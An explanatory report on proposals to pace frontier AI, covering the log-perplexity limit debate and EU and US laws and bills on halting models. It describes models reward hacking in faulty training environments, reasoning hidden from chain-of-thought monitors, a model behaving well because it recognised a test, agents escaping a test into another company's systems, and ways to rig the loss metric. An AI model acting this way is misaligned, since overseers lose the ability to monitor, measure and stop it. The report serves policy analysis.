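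If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to −3.22. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives a log-perplexity of about 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code as the test. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff saying they know this code "is not out there", so a low figure shouldn't just mean the model has memorised the answers. OpenAI published the results with Pachocki's essay, in which he linked several of them to new abilities. The third column below shows each figure as a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

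| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", of unknown kinds |

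Developers may not have long to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half. The faster rate is estimated from less than a year of data, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

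### The limit Pachocki proposed

Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge as models get better at prediction, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity. A threshold for a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, doesn't cover dangers nobody has foreseen. Benchmarks also stop being useful once models can answer nearly every question. Log-perplexity keeps falling as models improve, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

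He is especially worried about AI that finds better pretraining methods. OpenAI's models began producing mathematical results in rapid succession at about 0.76, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

His remedy is a set of common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying above an agreed value until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move to the next limit.

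Compared with the retailer's refund rule, the proposal has a measure, an action and the outline of a restart condition. It doesn't set a value for the limit or assign anyone to take the measurement or decide whether developers have reached the milestone. Pachocki wants shared methods for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be in place by the time anyone first uses such models, but he did not propose 0.70 as the stopping point.

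He conceded four weaknesses. One is that log-perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about, so a developer can't tell from a figure of 0.70 alone what to guard against. Mowshowitz adds that a fall in log-perplexity may not have caused the mathematical breakthroughs that came with it, since nearly everything about the models was improving.

The figures are also hard to compare between companies, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. If a second model predicted the same short text equally well overall but divided it into five tokens, its total of 3.22 would give a log-perplexity of 0.64 instead of 0.80. That difference is larger than the distance between the mathematical breakthroughs and the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing the total by the length of the text in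 bytes. If the text is 16 bytes long, both models score 3.22 / (16 × ln 2), or 0.29 bits per byte.

The lowest possible figure is also unknown, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If it were 0.60, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed 0.08 of 0.39, about a fifth of the avoidable error. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of 0.16, more than a third. The second step could therefore be the bigger advance even though the figure falls by less, and developers can't space a series of limits sensibly without knowing how close they are to the minimum.

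Finally, log-perplexity doesn't register improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan built much of his reply on this weakness.

### The stronger model that would pass

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and responded with Anthropic's own. He also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that the company uses to measure its pace of progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and 机器之心 both give these figures for OpenAI's models:

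| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI gave it large-scale reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Developers could have stopped o3 only by setting the limit above 0.902. GPT-4o's figure was only 0.002 away from o3's, although GPT-4o scores 22 points lower.

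Kaplan's data on Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a safety limit needs an upper bound on capability.

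The capability scores come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the argument. But Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, gives o1 and o3 similar scores of 142.7 and 147.1. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity despite being almost three years apart. A limit that froze pretraining at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to prevent the advances of those years.

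Kaplan took his clearest examples from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly and reinforcement learning was new. The 2026 figures are more favourable to Pachocki. 机器之心 gives loss and capability scores for seven Anthropic models from that year, from Fable 5 (0.250 and 169.9) to an unreleased model from November (0.225 and 186.3). In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score. The exception involves an internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower on capability.

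Lower loss may not have caused the higher scores, because Anthropic was also improving its reinforcement learning. METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as its log-perplexity, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Still, loss has recently been a better guide to a model's rank than GPT-4.5 and o3 would suggest.

Kaplan's example also counts against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki wrote of "other measurements" too. The outcome would depend heavily on how developers combined these with loss. Suppose developers also set a limit at a capability score of 145. If crossing either limit requires a halt, the rule stops GPT-4.5 and o3 but not GPT-4o or o1. If only crossing both requires a halt, all four models pass.

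### Once the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is especially vulnerable to this. A developer near the limit could change how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train with a method that isn't based on predicting the next token. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

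A developer could avoid the limit without intending to deceive anyone. If two methods lead to equally good products and one keeps the company from reaching the limit, its engineers will naturally choose that one. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so making it worse does almost no harm to sales. Kaplan argues that a company could lower its capability score only by selling a worse product or by misreporting the results, which an auditor would be more likely to discover.

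Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A very capable model could avoid ever producing the letter Z. It would assign Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its log-perplexity infinite. A less obvious version would work almost as well. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 could give one token in every thousand a probability of e^−100, which would add about 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the average and make the model appear to be at 0.80.

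Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expect auditors to notice blatant manipulation. They are less sure about honest disputes, such as whether a company that starts predicting several tokens at once has evaded the limit or just found a better method.

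The capability index can also be manipulated. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks to make their models look more capable than they are. A limit would give developers an incentive to make their models look less capable. Kaplan's argument about customers is weaker for models that a company never sells. A developer could test an internal model half-heartedly, report a modest score and still use the model to build its successor.

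### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit doesn't apply.

He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them contains a mistake, the model can learn to aim for a high score instead of doing what people wanted, and more training strengthens the habit. Some of the company's recent incidents involved faulty environments.

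To support the claim that larger pretrained models are easier to align, Kaplan compared four models that went through later training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the test. The comparison also tests the effect of enlarging the pretrained model, while his warning is about keeping that model small and adding more reinforcement learning.

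Pachocki has the opposite worry, that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that the range of tasks its models could complete without a written chain of thought grew as loss fell. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss more of the reasoning. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought when asked. But he replies that monitor models will improve as well.

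Whether a limit on pretraining makes AI safer therefore depends partly on whether a model's ability to reason out of sight grows faster than the monitors' ability to catch what the model does. Neither company has published a measurement that answers this question. Pachocki's milestone would at least require developers to answer it before they went further.

### Measures besides loss

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after training. These include a general capability score, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would examine unreleased models. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build the next one, as Anthropic now does for 14 days.

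These measures cover much more of the danger, and together they are harder to manipulate than one number. But a developer can get a capability score only after training the model, when it has already spent the money and may have staff waiting to use the model. The pace of research is harder still to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's doubling threshold showed. IT之家's summary of the proposal also gives no value at which any measure would require a halt.

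Either side would find it difficult to choose those values. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that the distance between two scores on the capability index depends on the assumptions behind it. Ten points near the top may not represent the same increase in ability as ten points lower down. Loss has a similar problem, so a developer can't tell from either scale alone how much danger the next step will add.

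Computing power is a simpler alternative, and regulators have used it because large pretraining runs need chips and energy that outsiders can track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this made the field unusually transparent and predictable while scale was the main source of progress. But on the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. Kaplan thinks better methods could keep a developer at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any training run.

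### The AI Futures analysis

Larsen and colleagues assessed a deliberately simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers would train no model with lower log-perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow progress.

Their main concern is that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the halt without using them, building up what the analysis calls an overhang. If OpenAI's methods kept improving at 0.156 a year during a six-month halt at 0.70, it could train a model at about 0.62 as soon as the halt ended. Somebody might also steal the unused methods, or one company could break the agreement and move ahead very quickly.

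A halt that creates an overhang does harm overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the value of the extra time, and developers could slow that progress by lifting the limit gradually. Other proposals have the same drawback, since a company that diverts computing power from capability research can later divert it back.

They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build still more capable AI within the limit. They nevertheless support the proposal because companies could extend a working standard to other kinds of progress, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, though Pachocki did not name one.

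In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting the research as well, by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit, because companies would have an incentive to relabel it as something else. Their limit would reduce the overhang, but auditors would have to classify thousands of projects instead of checking one number.

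### What developers have agreed to

The proposal that InfoCom reported came from a post of 30 November by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under it, every developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before passing a shared capability threshold. The post commits OpenAI to arguing for such a rule, but not to stopping at a particular point before one exists.

Altman and Brockman's post did not specify the value of the limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Developers will find it hard to agree on a value because they are in different positions. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. With a limit at 0.73, OpenAI would have to stop almost immediately while Microsoft kept catching up. A looser limit would let OpenAI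 keep more of its lead, and both companies know this before they negotiate.

An evaluator can fairly easily verify the loss of a known model, given access to the model and a secret set of test data. Finding a model that a company hasn't declared is harder. Evaluators working inside the company could help, but a developer in a country outside the agreement might not admit any. Without a penalty, the first company to pass the limit would give the others an excuse to follow. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control would need a cap on the rate of progress, but that Barak knows no good way to set or implement one.

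Developers have been much quicker to share figures than to accept a limit. Microsoft promised to keep publishing its pretraining progress, and Anthropic released its loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI's. By 5 December 2026, no developer appeared to have adopted a limit on log-perplexity, and OpenAI had not named a value at which it would stop.

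## What the law requires companies to decide in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own thresholds, judged for themselves whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite them. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit this freedom a little, and some proposed laws would limit it much more. These laws and proposals differ on whether a company must set a stopping criterion in advance, who may order a halt, and what happens to a company that does not comply.

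| Rule | Must the company fix a criterion? | Who may order a halt | Penalty for ignoring it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but somebody must be able to stop the system | Staff of the organisation using the system | Fines, once the duty applies |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for each serious risk | The company | None directly, but complying with the Act becomes harder to show |
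| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | It must publish thresholds, but need not promise to stop at them | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| NIST guidance (voluntary) | Recommended | The organisation using the system | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No, the bill lists the incidents that count | The US homeland security secretary | Up to $20 million a day |
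| Amodei's proposal (no bill yet) | No, thresholds would come from outside the company | A government agency | Not specified |

### A stop button without a stopping rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get a loan. Makers of these systems must let a human overseer interrupt them through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" so that the systems "come to a halt in a safe state". A separate article requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

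The Act therefore requires that somebody be able to stop the system, but leaves the organisation to decide when to stop it. Suppose a bank's loan system starts rejecting twice as many applicants from one district as it did last month. The overseer has a stop button and the authority to press it, but no figure for how large a change justifies doing so. The bank also has to decide what counts as a safe state, for example one in which human staff handle all pending applications.

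These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk uses. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposed delay did not change the content of the obligations.

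American guidance for organisations that use AI but don't build it comes closer to a full shutdown rule. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and that staff understand who is responsible for doing so. The provision is reproduced on myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*.

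NIST also suggests setting incident thresholds for deactivation, preparing backup systems, preserving evidence, investigating the cause and establishing criteria for redeployment. A retailer that followed this advice would have most of the refund rule from the first section, including the restart condition, but it would still have to choose the limit of six in 200 on its own. No regulator would punish it for not setting a limit, although a customer who sued over the agent's mistakes might ask why it had ignored well-known guidance.

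### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than Article 14 because developers that sign it must set the criterion themselves. Its safety chapter applies to models that could cause harm on a very large scale. For each risk of such harm, the developer must define tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be one the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer must define another criterion for whether that risk is acceptable.

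Signatories promise to develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must reduce the risk first, and withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. This commitment is more specific than the promises companies made in Seoul.

The company still chooses the tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether its model stays within that limit. A capability tier can leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, depends on a model breaking into "many" hardened systems. The Code gives European officials grounds to ask how many that is, but no agreed number to enforce.

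Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires companies to assess and reduce these risks whether or not they sign. Following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance. The Next Web describes OpenAI as a full signatory.

The European Commission has also been able to act against a general-purpose model itself since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be up to €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in annual revenue.

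Article 93 requires such a measure to be "necessary and appropriate" but sets no capability score or number of incidents at which the Commission must act. Officials may first hold a structured dialogue with the company and can make any commitments it offers binding. Those commitments could serve as a restart condition, though the two sides would negotiate them after the danger had appeared.

According to The Next Web, outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used this power because the AI Office, which supervises these models, publishes nothing about it. The power is also hard to apply to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI maintains that the model leading the attack was internal and never on the European market, so there was nothing to withdraw. It is unclear whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied, according to The Next Web.

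### How publication creates legal risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official summary reproduced by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, lists what the framework must contain, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

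SB 53 requires a developer to follow whatever framework it has published, but not to halt at those thresholds or hire an outside auditor. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification when they removed or loosened thresholds in 2025. A developer covered by SB 53 could no longer lawfully make such changes without publishing its reasons.

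SB 53 also protects certain employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious dangers, from retaliation for reporting them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. A covered engineer who sees managers ignore a threshold can report it with less fear of losing their job, but the law gives no employee the right to stop the work.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has SB 315. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described all three as transparency measures and argued that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

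SB 53 may not cover some of the most important models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. A developer with one model above the threshold must still have a framework, but it is much less clear whether it must apply that framework to its other models. Anthropic's proposal in June would have covered companies training models with more than 10²⁵ calculations if they also had large AI revenues or research budgets.

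Publishing a threshold exposes a company to legal action if its managers ignore it, whereas outsiders would probably never find out that they had ignored a private one. If the threshold was published under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Investors in a listed company may claim that its safety statements misled them, and somebody injured by the model may use the broken threshold as evidence that the company didn't take reasonable care.

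A company's lawyers can estimate this exposure roughly as

expected cost = chance of overriding the rule × chance that somebody proves it × cost if they do

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that managers will override the threshold, and that losing the resulting lawsuits would cost $1 billion. If the rule is "halt when the model solves six of these ten tasks", the test log shows whether the threshold was crossed, so the chance of proving a violation might be 90%. The expected cost is then $180 million. If the rule is "take appropriate measures when risk becomes severe", the chance of proving a violation might be 10%, and the expected cost falls to $20 million. The company's lawyers can therefore reduce its expected cost by $160 million by making the rule vaguer, without making the model any safer.

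This probably isn't the main reason thresholds are vague, because they were vague before SB 53 existed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described companies' if-then commitments as often vague and lacking extensive justification. He thought this was tolerable in first attempts that companies would test and improve. He also wanted policymakers to encourage frequent revision, which a law that punishes companies for breaking early drafts could discourage.

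The fines are too small to explain much of how companies behave. The penalty is $1 million, while Anthropic owes about $8 billion for six weeks of computing and infrastructure. Lawsuits and embarrassment threaten companies more than the fines do.

Companies also limit their legal exposure by writing one document for the law and keeping another as their main policy. OpenAI did this in May. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A separate legal document could still be useful if it contained a firm minimum. But if only the milder document is enforceable, a company can break the stricter one at little legal risk.

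### A kill switch in the government's hands

The US government has already had two frontier models taken offline without a predefined threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, after concluding that their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedures, and complains that the government had to improvise with a trade rule because it had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options".

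He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July that would supply a procedure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the model down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

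- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not reply within five days of the request, it would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

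The strongest argument for the bill is that it would give somebody without a product to launch the power to stop a covered model. It would also make companies prepare, by legally requiring them to be able to shut such a model down. The shutdown would not have to be automatic, so staff could still lose hours deciding whether to use it, as OpenAI's staff did in September. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an older version.

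Some of the listed incidents are defined more clearly than others, however. The secretary can check the number of deaths, but a system pursuing an unintended goal could be anything from an agent attacking a power grid to a chatbot that flatters users because flattery earned it high ratings. The bill leaves the secretary to distinguish between such cases. The bill also sets no condition for lifting an order, so a company wouldn't know what it had to show before switching the model back on.

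All four triggers concern behaviour, so a model like Astra, which could break into hardened systems but had not misbehaved, would not meet any of them. Lieu says the government acted in June because it feared attacks, so his bill would apparently not have authorised an emergency order then.

The bill might also have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in a test using an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. Arguably, the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped into another company's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". Even then, the bill might not apply because the model was unreleased.

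The bill may exempt new models. It covers a company if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, one released this year would have earned nothing last year, so it would be exempt during the months when people know least about it. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

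As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January.

### Amodei's waiting period

The Kill Switch Act would apply after an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the government to be able to act before one, and to limit training as well as use. The law outlined there would rely on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider control over the pace of progress.

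The eventual law would let the government block releases, internal use and training runs that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and Amodei's statement of support for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes these thresholds as ones companies would have to meet before advancing further. Amodei has not proposed values for the thresholds.

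Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with significantly greater capabilities to help build future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

Unlike the thresholds in earlier sections, this one doesn't require anyone to show that the new model is dangerous. The wait starts automatically, so a manager in a hurry could dispute only whether the model was significantly better than the last one.

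That exception could let a company make large gains in small steps without waiting. Suppose "significantly" means five points on a capability index, and a company trains three models in a row that each gain four. If the law compares each model with the one before, none has to wait, although the third is 12 points ahead of where the company started. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, because the second model, eight points ahead, would trigger the rule.

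Anthropic has recently produced a new internal model about every five weeks. At that pace, a 90-day wait would leave researchers working with a model two or three behind the newest.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A 14-day wait kept up throughout would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. These forecasts are very uncertain, but even on favourable assumptions the longer wait would add only months, and Lifland thinks safety research needs many years.

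Others agree that the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told reporters that it would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Westover and Sheffield argue that regulators can't reliably tell which models are dangerous, so approving them one at a time could give risky work official backing. Lifland accepts that officials would face disputed judgement calls, but would still rather have officials judge AI products than let companies judge their own. He seems right, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to decide whether to restrain models their revenue depended on.

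The opposite objection is that the agency would have too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would control the switch. He also fears that the largest companies could keep competitors out through rules that only they can afford to follow.

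Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but an official who can block any frontier model could still use that power to punish a company for its politics. Publishing the thresholds before anyone knows which company will reach them first would make such abuse harder. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. If slowing it becomes necessary, they would first specify thresholds for automated AI research, then give companies that exceed them incentives to move resources to safer work. They warn against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused.

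Critics also doubt that Anthropic will support a strong version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities, and wants states to remain free to go further. He also opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits, a position that would preserve most of the legal exposure described above.

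His proposal has no bill text yet. The closest bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws offering more protection.

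Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if they all voted together. Wiblin sees signs that enough Republicans could support kill switches and whistleblower protections, but thinks a strong general law would be much harder to pass.
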